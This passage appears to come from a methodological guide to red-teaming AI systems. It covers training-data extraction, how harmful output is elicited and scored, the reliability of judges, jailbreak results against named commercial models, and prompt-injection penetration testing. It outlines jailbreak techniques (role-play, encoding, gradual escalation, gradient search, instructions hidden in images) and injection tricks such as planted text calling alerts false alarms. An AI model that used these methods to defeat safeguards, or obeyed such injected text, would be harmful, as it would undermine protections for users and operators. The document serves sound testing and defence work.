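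p = (1 + number of controls scoring at least as high as the candidate) / (N + 1).

If four of 999 controls score at least as high as the candidate, p is 5/1000, or 0.5%. Provided that the controls are comparable, a text from outside the training data would rank that high at most 0.5% of the time. A tester who checks 10,000 such texts at that level should expect up to 50 false alarms.

Cooper and colleagues applied this to OLMo 2 32B, an open model whose training data is public. They gave it the first 50 tokens of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and of 5,000 later passages, which it should not have been able to memorise. The model reproduced the next ten tokens for 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the later ones, so about 24% of the apparent extractions reflected predictable text. For the next 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the single match behind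 the second figure turned out to be text from the training data. This supports the usual minimum of 50 tokens, or about 37 words.

A delivery address is much shorter than that. To show that a model had memorised customers' addresses, the shop would need matched controls, such as the addresses of customers who joined after training. It could also plant fictitious records containing long random numbers in the training data, then test whether the trained model can complete them.

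### What testers have extracted from recent models

The same researchers then tested Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, for memorisation of whole books, using a later book by the same author as the control for each one. Against this control, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. They found effectively no memorisation of another thriller, *Killer Instinct*.

Much of what a model has memorised is out of an attacker's reach. If a passage appears with probability p on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is

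1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

To have a 95% chance of extracting a passage, an attacker needs about 3/p attempts, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Cooper and colleagues treat 100,000 attempts as a realistic limit, which requires a p of at least about 0.00003. Only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* could be extracted word for word within that limit. An attacker sending a thousand requests a second would need several times the age of the universe to extract some of the other memorised passages.

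In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial services in August and September 2025. They supplied the opening of a book, asked for an exact continuation, then kept asking for more. They counted only near-verbatim passages with at least 100 matching words, to exclude coincidental matches. The table gives their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

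| Model | Share of the book | Longest passage | Cost of the continuation requests | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 | Yes |

The settings differed between models, so the results in the table can't be used to rank them. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so it may have memorised more than it produced. As a control, the researchers tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models had been trained, and none of the models got past the opening. GPT-4.1 also wrote several paragraphs in the style of *A Game of Thrones*, with the right characters and events. A reader who knew the book only vaguely might have mistaken them for the original, but none of the text counted as extraction.

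All four models are now more than a year old. Most of the books were also ones that Llama was known to have memorised heavily, and the test recovered 10% or less for most of the copyrighted titles. The results are weak evidence of whether an attacker could extract a customer's address that appeared once in the training data.

In September 2026, Cooper, a co-author of both studies, disputed a much larger claim in another paper. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* had reported recovering up to 85–90% of some books from models that were fine-tuned, or trained further, on a small set of texts. Its measure counted any match of five or more words with any part of the book, pooled over 100 outputs for each excerpt. For a book of 300 excerpts, that is 30,000 outputs, or about 100 times as much text as the book. Each prompt also contained a detailed summary of the excerpt, and there was no control book. Cooper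 accepts the longest matches, of several hundred words, as genuine extraction. The 85–90% figure could still be partly right, but without controls nobody can say how much of it is coincidence.

### Why deleting a row is not enough

If a customer asks the shop to delete her data, the developers can remove her row from the database, and the order tool will no longer find it. They also have to remove copies from logs, backups and any searchable collection so that her data does not appear in new contexts. They cannot delete her data in the same way from a model trained on her old conversations, because training adjusted billions of weights slightly in response to each text, and no single weight holds her address.

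A filter can block the address in the model's replies, but the weights still contain it, and a request for it in another format might get past the filter. Retraining the model without the data is the dependable remedy, but it is expensive, so it is better to leave such data out from the start. Developers who try to remove it from a finished model have trouble proving that it is gone, because a failed extraction may mean only that the tester used the wrong prompt.

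The shop can largely avoid this risk by sending conversations only to a provider that doesn't train on them. If it fine-tunes its own support model, it takes on the risk itself. *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (2026) studies this kind of system.

| | Database dump | Leakage from context | Training-data extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the data sits | Rows in tables | Instructions, documents and tool results in the current context | The model's weights |
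| Access needed | An input that reaches a flawed query | A chat with the model, or a way to place text in someone else's context and an exit to read | Many requests to the model |
| Certainty of the result | Exact and repeatable | High if a planted random string arrives, otherwise open to invention | Statistical, based on long matches or matched controls |
| Completeness | Everything the account can read, confirmed by a row count | Only what the application put into the context | An unknown share of the training data |
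| Remedy | Parameterised queries and narrower permissions | Keep untrusted text away from private data, close the exits, keep secrets out of prompts | Leave the data out of training, or retrain without it |

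## How testers elicit and score harmful output

Testers write down what they mean by harm before they send the first message, because they can't check harmful output against a record the way they can check an extracted customer address against the order database. If the shop assistant tells a customer that her cracked kettle will be fine for another week, somebody has to decide whether that counts as a failure, and reasonable people might disagree.

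### From a written policy to a rate

The shop's policy might say that the assistant fails if it encourages anyone to keep using a product with a damaged cable, heating element or water container, even if the reply includes a warning. Without that last clause, two judges could easily score a reply differently when it contains both bad advice and a warning. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found that jailbreak studies seldom state such criteria. Some of the test requests weren't harmful. Junjie Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests to test whether models would break AI companies' usage policies, but one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Ten others concerned political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering one of these ten would clearly break OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were clearly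 acceptable. Depending on the model, 31% to 52% of the 160 requests succeeded without any jailbreak, which may be due more to the choice of requests than to weaknesses in the models.

The tester then chooses which user to imitate, such as a worried customer with a question about her kettle or a prankster who wants a screenshot of the assistant writing racist abuse. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user encounters it by accident than when an adversary works to get it, yet most safety research assumes an adversary.

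Testers write some inputs by hand and often have a model produce more. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research organisation FAR.AI, used 360 requests about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber attacks. For the more technical half, outside specialists checked that each request made scientific sense and that rewording could not make it harmless. A question about how to buy a gun in order to shoot a crowd would fail the second check, because without the stated purpose it only asks how to buy a gun.

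The tester sends each input, usually several times, and keeps the full replies together with the model's version and settings. For the shop, the inputs should go through the chat window, because the developers' instructions and any filters affect the result. A judge (a person, a program or another model) then compares each reply with the policy. The share of replies that fail is the estimated rate.

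### Methods and the access they need

The simplest method is to ask for the harmful output directly. This shows what the model does by default, and testers need that baseline to tell whether a more elaborate method adds anything. In role-play, the tester presents the request as part of a story or a job. Testers can also disguise a request by changing its form, for example by translating or encoding it. All of these methods can be tried by anyone with access to a chat window.

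Testers can start a conversation with harmless questions and move towards the forbidden subject in small steps. Kumari's *Explained* cites Microsoft's finding that one such technique, Crescendo, could get past safety filters in fewer than ten exchanges. Testers need only a chat window for this, provided that the application remembers earlier messages.

A second model can also write the attack, read the target's reply and revise the wording until the attack works. The tester needs a way to send many messages automatically, an attacking model that won't refuse to write the attacks, and usually a judge to score each attempt. The provider may notice the traffic and close the account.

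Gradient search needs the target model's weights. A program uses them to calculate how changes to the input would alter the probability of the reply the tester wants. It swaps tokens, keeps the swaps that raise this probability, and repeats. The result is often a string of nonsense attached to the request. Testers without the weights sometimes run the search on an open model, then try the string on the closed one.

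Bullwinkel and colleagues found that basic methods often work as well as gradient search, and sometimes better. Gradient search takes a lot of computation and requires the model's weights, which outsiders can't get for most commercial systems. An attacker can usually exploit other parts of the application too. Criminals also seem to prefer basic methods. Apruzzese and colleagues examined 100 web pages that had apparently fooled a machine-learning filter for phishing, in which fake pages collect people's passwords. The pages relied on simple tricks such as cropping an image or stretching a company's logo.

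In newer work, Timm and colleagues collected 67 techniques, mostly from public sources, and combined them at random into 1,000 attacks. One experienced tester put together another 500 by hand. They called an attack universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of the five subject areas. Against Grok 4.5, a model from SpaceXAI, 6.3% of the random attacks and 77% of the handmade ones were universal. None of these attacks used gradients or adapted to the model's replies, so the difference came from one person's knowledge of what tends to work.

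### Three exercises at Microsoft

In one exercise, Microsoft's red team tried to elicit content that could help with illegal activities from a model that takes a picture and a text prompt and replies in text. The model usually refused when the testers typed the request, but it often complied when they put the instructions in the picture. Microsoft classifies this technique as prompt injection.

In the second exercise, the testers held a series of conversations with a chatbot while playing a person in distress, such as someone who had lost a loved one or who spoke of self-harm. Such a user isn't attacking the system. A reply can be dangerous without containing forbidden words, for example by agreeing that things are hopeless. Deciding which replies are acceptable takes expertise that most security testers lack, so the team was working on guidelines with specialists in psychology, sociology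 and medicine. The guidelines describe each scenario, give examples of acceptable and risky replies, and grade the harm each could do to the user. Bullwinkel and colleagues report no failure rate for this exercise.

In the third, the testers examined how an image generator portrayed men and women. They wrote prompts that left the gender open, such as one about a secretary talking to a boss, generated 50 pictures for each prompt and labelled the people in them by hand. The harm lies in the pattern across many pictures. No single picture could count as a failure, because some bosses are men and some secretaries are women. An average user could contribute to the pattern with an innocent prompt.

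Fifty pictures are enough to reveal a strong pattern but not a mild one. If the generator drew half of its bosses as women, a sample of 50 would typically contain between 18 and 32 women. A result of 2 would therefore be hard to attribute to chance, while 21 would be little evidence of a skew. The policy also has to set a target for the generator, such as equal numbers or the actual proportions in the workforce. Bullwinkel and colleagues published four sample pictures but no counts.

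### What an attack success rate measures

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the outcome the tester sought. Many papers instead report the share of goals reached, where each goal may get many attempts. If a tester tries each of ten harmful requests ten times and gets one harmful reply per request, the success rate is 10% by attempts and 100% by goals.

The formula for the chance of extracting a memorised passage in n attempts, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, also gives the chance of at least one successful attack, where p is now the chance that a single attempt succeeds. With a 1% chance per attempt, 100 independent attempts succeed at least once about 63% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that ignored this effect. It reported 89% success for a new attack and 31% for an older one, but the new attack was tried 392 times on each request and the older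 one only once. With a 1% chance per attempt, 392 independent attempts have a 98% chance of at least one success. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent plain requests 50 times each to Llama 2 7B, an old model from Meta, at a high temperature, and got at least one success for 83% of them. In another study, the best of 17 jailbreaks had reached 88% on the same model. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different judges, but much of that jailbreak's apparent power may have come from repetition.

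The same formula shows how much a clean result proves. If a tester makes 300 independent attempts and none succeeds, the 95% upper bound on p is the value that would produce such a run 5% of the time:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 1%.

If a large number of attempts, n, produces no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. A tester who wanted to rule out a failure rate above one in 10,000 at that confidence level would need about 30,000 attempts without a failure.

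All of this assumes that attempts are independent, and often they aren't. Attempts made in a single conversation can influence one another, as in the TicketOracle trials. An attacker who learns from each refusal improves over time. The provider may also change a filter partway through the test.

Some requests succeed more often than others, even when every attempt starts a fresh conversation. An average success rate of 1% could mean that every request has a 1% chance, so 100 attempts at each would succeed at least once for about 63% of them. It could also mean that one request in a hundred always works and the rest never do, in which case repeating requests doesn't help. 300 attempts without a success, 100 at each of three requests, are therefore weak evidence about a fourth request. If the results depend entirely on the request, the tester has only three observations, and the upper bound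 on the share of requests that work is 63%.

### How judge error distorts the rate

Suppose 100 of 10,000 outputs are harmful. A judge catches 95% of the harmful outputs but wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,900, which is 198. It flags 293 outputs, and only 95 of them, about a third, are harmful. The reported rate is 2.9% when the true rate is 1%.

Chouldechova and colleagues give the general relationship. If a is the true rate, t the share of harmful outputs that the judge catches and f the share of harmless ones that it flags, the expected reported rate is

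r = t·a + f·(1 − a).

A tester who knows t and f can work backwards:

a = (r − f) / (t − f).

In the example, this gives (0.0293 − 0.02) / 0.93, or 1%. But if the judge flags 2.5% of harmless outputs instead of the assumed 2%, the true rate is about half that. When failures are rare, it is therefore safer for people to read all 293 flagged outputs, plus a random sample of the others to look for harmful ones the judge missed.

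False flags matter more when an attack makes many attempts, because a single flag can count as a success. If a judge flags 2% of harmless replies, an attack that never works still has about an 87% chance of being scored as successful after 100 attempts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this in Best-of-N, an attack that makes small random changes to a request and tries up to 10,000 versions. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest after correction for false flags.

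### How reliable judges are

The crudest judge is a program that looks for refusal phrases such as "I cannot help" and counts any reply without one as a successful attack. *PandaGuard* (2025) reports that such a judge gave much higher success rates than judges based on language models, probably because a reply can be useless without containing a refusal.

In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) compared four model-based judges with the majority verdict of three people on 596 outputs. One judge was a classifier trained for the task, and the others were small chat models given a short grading instruction. Precision is the share of a judge's flags that are correct, and recall is the share of harmful outputs that it flags.

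| Judge | Type | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | Trained for the task | 83.5% | 97.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Chat model | 81.0% | 64.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Chat model | 94.0% | 17.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Chat model | 88.9% | 5.9% |

The smallest judge missed 94% of the harmful outputs, so a company that relied on it could mistake a dangerous model for a safe one. Gao then added a refusal sentence to the start of harmful outputs that the judges had correctly flagged and left the rest unchanged. The chat models reversed between 39% and 88% of their verdicts, while the classifier reversed fewer than 1%. But a gradient search using the classifier's own weights changed its verdict in 21 of 30 cases. Gao didn't tune the grading instruction, and better wording might have helped the chat models catch more harmful outputs.

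Gao recommends multiplying a reported success rate by the judge's precision. This works only if harmful outputs are about as common in the test as they were in the data used to check the judge. About 45% of Gao's 596 outputs were harmful, and the judge wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless ones. If only 1% of outputs were harmful, the same judge would flag nearly 17% of all outputs, and only 6% of the flagged outputs would be harmful. Multiplying by the measured precision of 83.5% would give a success rate of 14% instead of 1%. The formula with t and f avoids this error, but its accuracy depends on how well t and f are estimated.

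Other recent studies also found large errors. *MultiBreak* (2026) scored the same models with two recent judges, and the resulting attack success rates differed by about 30% for two of the models. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) tested small judges that had to label outputs as compliance, evasion or refusal. One of them could agree with a much stronger judge on nearly four-fifths of outputs and still under-report jailbreaks more than twentyfold, because it labelled compliant replies as evasive. This mistake was especially likely when requests were framed as fiction or as questions about the past.

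Schwinn and colleagues compared four widely used judges with human labels on 6,642 outputs and found that the judges did little better than chance. In contrast, *GuidedBench* (2025) found that model judges agreed with two human experts on 88% to 97% of 700 outputs, while the experts agreed with each other on 93%.

The choice of outputs probably explains much of this disagreement. Schwinn and colleagues asked people to label only outputs that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed the obvious refusals and left the difficult cases. The *GuidedBench* outputs were a random sample from a full set of tests. If most outputs in such a sample are plain refusals, a judge can agree with people on nearly all of them and still fail on the few that aren't. Testers should therefore check how a judge performs on suspicious replies from the model under test, since overall agreement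 may hide the errors. Using several judges only partly helps, because Schwinn and colleagues found cases in which the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

FAR.AI's leaderboard was carefully designed but probably undercounts universal jailbreaks, because its judge misses real jailbreaks more often than it wrongly flags harmless replies. The judge, a set of three automatic graders, counted a success only if the reply complied, addressed the request and contained enough harmful detail from a prepared list. On 600 outputs with human labels, it wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless ones but missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks, and 33% of those in biology. At that rate, an attack that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. The miss rate for strong attacks may be lower, since the checked sample deliberately included many replies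 that the judge had scored as failures.

### How well current models resist

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says that government testers found universal jailbreaks for every system they tested. In tests on biological weapons, which companies guard against more heavily than most subjects, one model took an expert ten minutes to jailbreak, while another, released six months later, took more than seven hours. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that an attack on a single model could take five hours for biological requests and ten minutes for other harmful content. The figure for other harmful content is more relevant to the shop, whose concerns are abuse and bad advice about kettles.

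FAR.AI's tests in June and July 2026 again found wide differences between companies. Finding a universal jailbreak by randomly combining known techniques cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of the 1,500 attacks was universal against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that finding one for either would cost at least $14,000. But even if none of 1,000 random attacks is universal, up to 0.3% of all possible combinations could be. The techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, so about 300,000 universal jailbreaks could remain. FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies.

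That omission matters because adaptive attacks are often much more effective. *aiXamine* (2026) scored models out of 100 for resistance to three kinds of jailbreak. The last column shows scores against attacks that a second model kept refining.

| Model | Fixed jailbreaks | Encoded requests | Refined attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | 99.5 | 99.9 | 96 |
| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 96.8 | 75 |
| Grok 4.1 | 99.1 | 97.1 | 38 |
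| Gemini 3 | 94.9 | 96.2 | 20 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99 |

A company that tested only the first two kinds would have seen almost no difference between these models. Despite its high score, Qwen3.5-27B offers limited protection because its weights are public. According to the UK AI Security Institute, basic techniques can cheaply remove such a model's refusals, and whoever runs it can switch off any separate filters.

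Expert attackers have also had more success against OpenAI's models than FAR.AI did. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reported that the institute's testers needed about six hours to get hacking tips from the newest ChatGPT. Penligent, a security vendor, writes that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 describes universal jailbreaks for cyber attacks in every round of the institute's pre-release testing, some developed within hours. OpenAI says it blocked the specific attacks before release.

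The institute's testers may have had advantages that a criminal lacks. For earlier tests of its biological safeguards, OpenAI gave them unreleased prototypes, versions of its models without some of the guardrails, and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off some protections so that the testers could attack the remaining ones separately. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but the time it takes is a poor guide to how long an outsider would need.

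OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI failed to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, which seems inconsistent with the 59% refusal rate. The results probably differ because OpenAI measured the model's own refusals on attacks chosen for their difficulty, while FAR.AI tested the complete service, including separate filters. Those filters protect a business that uses the model only if the business's provider applies them.

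Newer models aren't always more resistant to attack. FAR.AI's *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) counted an attempt as successful if at least four of five judges called the reply harmful. A single persuasive message succeeded in 0.42% of attempts against Claude Fable 5 and in 7.63% against its successor, Fable 5.1. Some developers also leave old weaknesses unfixed. *Security Stress Test* (2026), also from FAR.AI, reports success rates of 98% to 100% against DeepSeek-V4-Pro and says a public jailbreak for the previous version still worked unchanged.

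A successful jailbreak doesn't necessarily produce a useful answer, since disguising a harmful request can confuse the model. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect at Anthropic with 28 jailbreaks and five ability tests. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost 33.1% of its performance on average, while the much stronger Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7%. At the same jailbreak success rate, a stronger model may therefore be more dangerous. In autumn 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, published a first framework for grading the severity of jailbreaks. It covers only safeguards against cyber attacks, so a shop would have to decide for itself how serious it is when its assistant recommends a cracked kettle.

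## How the two kinds of testing compare

Suppose a tester spends a week testing the shop assistant and reports two problems. A logged-in customer can read someone else's order, and the assistant sometimes tells customers that a cracked kettle is safe to use. The write-ups might look like this (the figures are invented).

| | Another customer's order | Advice about a cracked kettle |
|---|---|---|
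| Rule broken | Customers may see only their own orders | The assistant must not encourage anyone to keep using a damaged kettle, even with a warning |
| Person the tester imitated | A customer who wants other people's addresses | A customer who wants tea before the replacement arrives |
| Method | Log in as one fictitious customer and ask for another's order | Ask 40 questions about damaged kettles, each in five new conversations |
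| Result | The order appeared in 20 of 20 direct calls to the tool and 13 of 20 chat requests | One reader found that 9 of 200 replies broke the rule, and a second reader agreed about 7 of them |
| Cause | The query has no condition on the customer number | Unknown, but all 9 replies answered three questions that called the crack small |
| Severity | High, because one attacker could copy every order | Uncertain, because bad advice is rare but could lead to burns |
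| Remedy | Take the customer number from the login session | Send a fixed safety message when a customer mentions damage, then repeat the test |

The tester can prove the first finding by comparing the tool's reply with the fictitious customer's record. The second finding depends on how a reader interprets the assistant's wording. In the two disputed replies, the assistant said that a hairline crack usually holds for a few days and that the customer should stop if water leaked. One reader took this as encouragement and the other as a caution. The shop can resolve this by making its policy more precise, but then someone has to rescore all 200 replies.

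The order flaw does harm only if somebody looks for it. Nobody may ever do so, or one person may copy every order in a night. The bad advice can harm customers without an attacker. If 1,000 customers a year asked about damaged kettles, and the test questions were typical, about 45 would receive it. The shop would still have to guess how many of those would burn themselves, so it is hard to say which finding is more severe.

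A developer who reads the faulty query can see why it fails and predict that adding one condition will protect every order. Nobody can read a model's weights that way. The tester could ask the three questions again without the word "small". If the bad advice disappeared, that would be good evidence that "small" was the trigger, but the tester still wouldn't know which other words have the same effect.

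The tester can also cover more of the possible cases when looking for missing access checks. The assistant has three tools that take only a few values each, so the tester can try them all. But customers can describe a damaged kettle in any number of ways, and the 40 questions don't test how the assistant answers questions about toasters.

### Exceptions to the usual contrast

The order flaw was fully reproducible only when the tester called the tool directly. Through the chat window, the model refused seven of the 20 requests. These two findings therefore fit the common view, that security flaws are clear and reproducible while harmful outputs are random and disputed, less well than they seem to.

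Some security flaws appear only some of the time, even in software without a model. One example is a race condition, where the result depends on the timing of two operations. Suppose the refund tool checks that an order hasn't already been refunded, calls the payment service to issue the refund, and then records it. If a second request is checked before the first refund is recorded, it also passes, and the shop pays twice. The gap may last only a few thousandths of a second, so a tester who sends pairs of simultaneous requests might succeed once in 50 attempts. A developer who tried it five times would then have about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

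Security experts also disagree about severity, as Microsoft and the US National Vulnerability Database did over EchoLeak. Testers cannot always see the cause of a problem either. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) points out that closed-source programs and badly documented code can also be black boxes.

Some harmful output, however, leaves little to dispute. A sexual image of a child is illegal in many countries whatever the prompt said, and a judge doesn't need a detailed policy to classify it. Harmful output can also be highly reproducible, as it was in FAR.AI's tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Sometimes the cause may be a single line of text. If the shop's developers had told the assistant to discourage returns for cosmetic damage, it might reassure nearly everyone with a cracked kettle, and deleting that instruction might solve the problem.

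The usual contrast is therefore only a tendency, and it mixes the question of whether results are repeatable with the question of whether people agree on them. Results vary when they depend on chance, such as a model's choice of tokens or a server's timing. People dispute results when they haven't agreed on what counts as a failure. Security testers usually start with widely accepted rules, such as that strangers may not read a customer's address, but model testers often have to write their own. *Revisiting AI Red Teaming*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the classification of failures and harms deeply subjective in many cases. It describes a public exercise whose judges worked an entire weekend to assess each report by hand.

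### Penetration as induced behaviour

Some attacks make a system fail at its job without breaking into anything. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) proposes a definition of penetration that includes them. Under this definition, an attacker penetrates an AI system by making it violate an operational objective, provided the attack is feasible under an explicit threat model.

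An operational objective is a result or limit that the system must maintain even under attack. It must be specific enough to test, such as "customers may see only their own orders" rather than "the assistant should be trustworthy". A threat model describes who the attacker is, what they can reach and what they can do. A trained model must also have materially shaped the behaviour, such as a recommendation or a tool call.

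Their main example is an assistant in a security operations centre, where analysts watch for attacks on an organisation's network. The assistant summarises alerts, looks up information about threats and recommends a severity for each incident. The security objective is that no serious incident is downgraded, closed or left out of the reports to analysts without enough evidence and an analyst's confirmation. The attacker is an outsider with no password and no access to the system prompt or the weights, but they control the wording of their own web pages, file names and email headers, which the assistant reads when it investigates an incident. The attacker plants a sentence in this text saying that alerts of this kind are false alarms. If the assistant follows that sentence, it may recommend closing the incident, and the analyst may never examine it properly.

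To test this, the tester first runs a known serious alert without the planted text and confirms that the assistant escalates it. The tester then adds the text and repeats the run many times, recording the model version, the settings, the retrieved documents and every tool call. Before testing, the tester fixes a list of failures, which includes a severity rating below the escalation threshold and a summary that omits important evidence, but not a clumsy sentence or an irrelevant invented detail. Allahbakhsh and colleagues report no trials of their own, so the example explains the method but doesn't show how often real assistants would fail.

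The definition includes attacks that don't compromise any server or password, and harm that occurs through a person, such as an analyst who trusts a misleading summary. The attack doesn't have to work every time, because even a rare failure can matter if the consequences are serious. How many trials a tester needs and how to score severity are still open questions. According to Allahbakhsh and colleagues, existing scores were not designed to account for factors such as how much authority the model has and whether people can reverse its actions.

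The definition excludes errors that no attacker caused and attacks that need more access than the threat model grants. If an attacker changes the assistant's behaviour without violating an objective, the tester reports a susceptibility, not a penetration. A penetration that works only with certain settings or permissions counts as conditional. If the tester finds nothing, they can conclude only that the tested attack scenarios failed under the stated assumptions.

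Under these rules, a customer who gets another person's order through the chat has penetrated the shop's system. The kettle advice involved no attacker, so it is an ordinary model failure, which Allahbakhsh and colleagues would leave to quality assurance. The same advice would be a penetration if a hostile review had led the assistant to write it and the shop had made safe advice one of its objectives, though the customer could burn herself either way. A shop that commissioned only a penetration test might therefore never learn about the failure its customers are more likely to meet.

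Test results depend heavily on who writes the objectives. A prankster's jailbreak that produces abusive text counts as a penetration only if the shop has listed "never produce abusive text" as an objective. Allahbakhsh and colleagues accept that objectives depend on context and partly on values. Their definition can't remove disagreement over objectives, but it requires the shop to address it before the test, when nobody knows which choice would make the results look better.

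The wording also has a gap. According to the paper, its definition still covers conventional break-ins, yet it requires behaviour that a model shaped. If someone copies the order database through a flaw in the shop's old search box, no model has shaped the behaviour. The shop should make sure the agreed scope explicitly includes such attacks.

### Why the number of successful attacks misleads

A penetration tester who copies 10,000 orders through one missing check reports one flaw. People who test models often can't group their results by the line of code at fault, so they tend to report the number of successful attacks, which can grow even when they learn nothing new.

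*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) examined this problem with two automated attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Both use reinforcement learning to train a language model to write prompt injections, rewarding the model for each success so that similar attempts become more likely. Developers can collect the successful injections and use them to train an agent to resist attacks, and a larger collection should produce a safer agent.

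PISmith succeeded at least once in 68.75% of 560 practice tasks against a small model, Qwen3-4B, and collected 7,132 successful injections. RL-Hammer succeeded in 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers trained a separate copy of the agent on each collection, then attacked both copies with three methods that neither had encountered. They repeated this with a second model, Llama-3.1-8B. They also tried two ways of training the agents, reinforcement learning and imitation of recorded correct behaviour. The table gives the number of tasks, out of 40, in which the most successful of the three methods worked, so lower numbers mean a safer agent.

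| Model | Training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 |
| Qwen3-4B | Imitation | 6 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Imitation | 6 | 8 |

PISmith's collection produced the weaker agent in three of the four comparisons, but three of the four gaps were only one or two tasks. Even a gap as large as 19 against 11 would arise by chance about one time in ten if the two agents were equally robust. The two Llama collections were also nearly the same size (1,783 and 1,671 injections), so those comparisons are little help in judging the effect of collection size. The study supports the claim that thousands of extra injections need not make an agent safer, but it is weak evidence that they make it less safe.

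The 40 tasks were also unusually hard to defend. The researchers picked them because simple attacks on them had already worked against the unprotected Qwen3-4B (Zorz, 2026, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*). The rates would probably be lower on ordinary tasks.

According to He and colleagues, the likely explanation is that both attackers found a few techniques that worked and kept rewording them, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished or presenting the attacker's task as an item on a to-do list. Both attackers had features meant to encourage variety, but these applied to the wording rather than the technique. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that it could satisfy its variety check by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

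The researchers measured repetition indirectly. They had a language model describe the technique behind each successful injection, then reduced the descriptions to a set of recurring techniques. Another model graded, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well this set explained attacks from a separate collection. If an attacker kept finding new techniques, the score should rise as its successful injections accumulated. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20. PISmith's score stagnated or drifted downwards after early training.

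The downward drift is odd, because adding attacks to a collection can't remove techniques from it. He and colleagues suggest that repeated attacks may have crowded the rarer ones out of the set. This makes the score an imperfect measure. Most of the extra injections were probably copies, but that has not been proven. When the researchers rewarded their own attacker for techniques the set did not yet cover, its score on Qwen3-4B reached about 0.60. *AutoPI* (2026), a paper from the same month, also treats variety of technique as a goal in itself, and notes that most earlier injection attackers did not.

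The attack count can also hide damage to an agent's normal work. The Llama agent completed 40.21% of ordinary tasks before training, but 15.46% after learning by imitation from RL-Hammer's attacks. An agent that finishes so little may fail at the attacker's tasks too, which could partly explain its low figures in the table.

For the shop, this means that the number of bad replies about kettles (nine) is less informative than the number of questions that produced them (three). If the tester had asked each of those questions 100 times, there would have been far more bad replies, but the developers would have learned little more about what to fix.

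### Whether AI red teaming belongs to cybersecurity

Sinha and colleagues, most of whom work at Carnegie Mellon University, argue that AI red teaming should become a specialised form of cyber red teaming. They draw on an earlier review, by several of the same people, of 99 papers about AI red teaming and 69 about cyber red teaming. Every AI paper described an attack on an AI component, but none described scanning, vulnerability analysis, conventional exploits or the preparations a team makes with the system's owner. The cyber papers covered more stages of a test, but none mentioned an attack on an AI component.

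These counts measure what researchers write about, which may differ from what testers do. Microsoft's AI red team, for example, used both scanning and a conventional exploit against the video-processing service. The clean split may also come partly from how the review sorted its papers, since it would naturally put an article about attacking a chatbot in the AI group.

The main argument for merging the two kinds of testing is that attackers take the easiest route, whether it leads through the model or the software around it. A team that tests only one of the two therefore can't imitate them properly. Cyber red teams also have things that AI red teams often lack, such as agreed rules of engagement, detailed profiles of attackers and well-maintained tools. Many AI red-teaming tools are unmaintained research code. Sinha and colleagues add that cybersecurity has already adapted to the internet,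 cloud services and connected household devices, and has long dealt with some flaws that nobody can fully patch.

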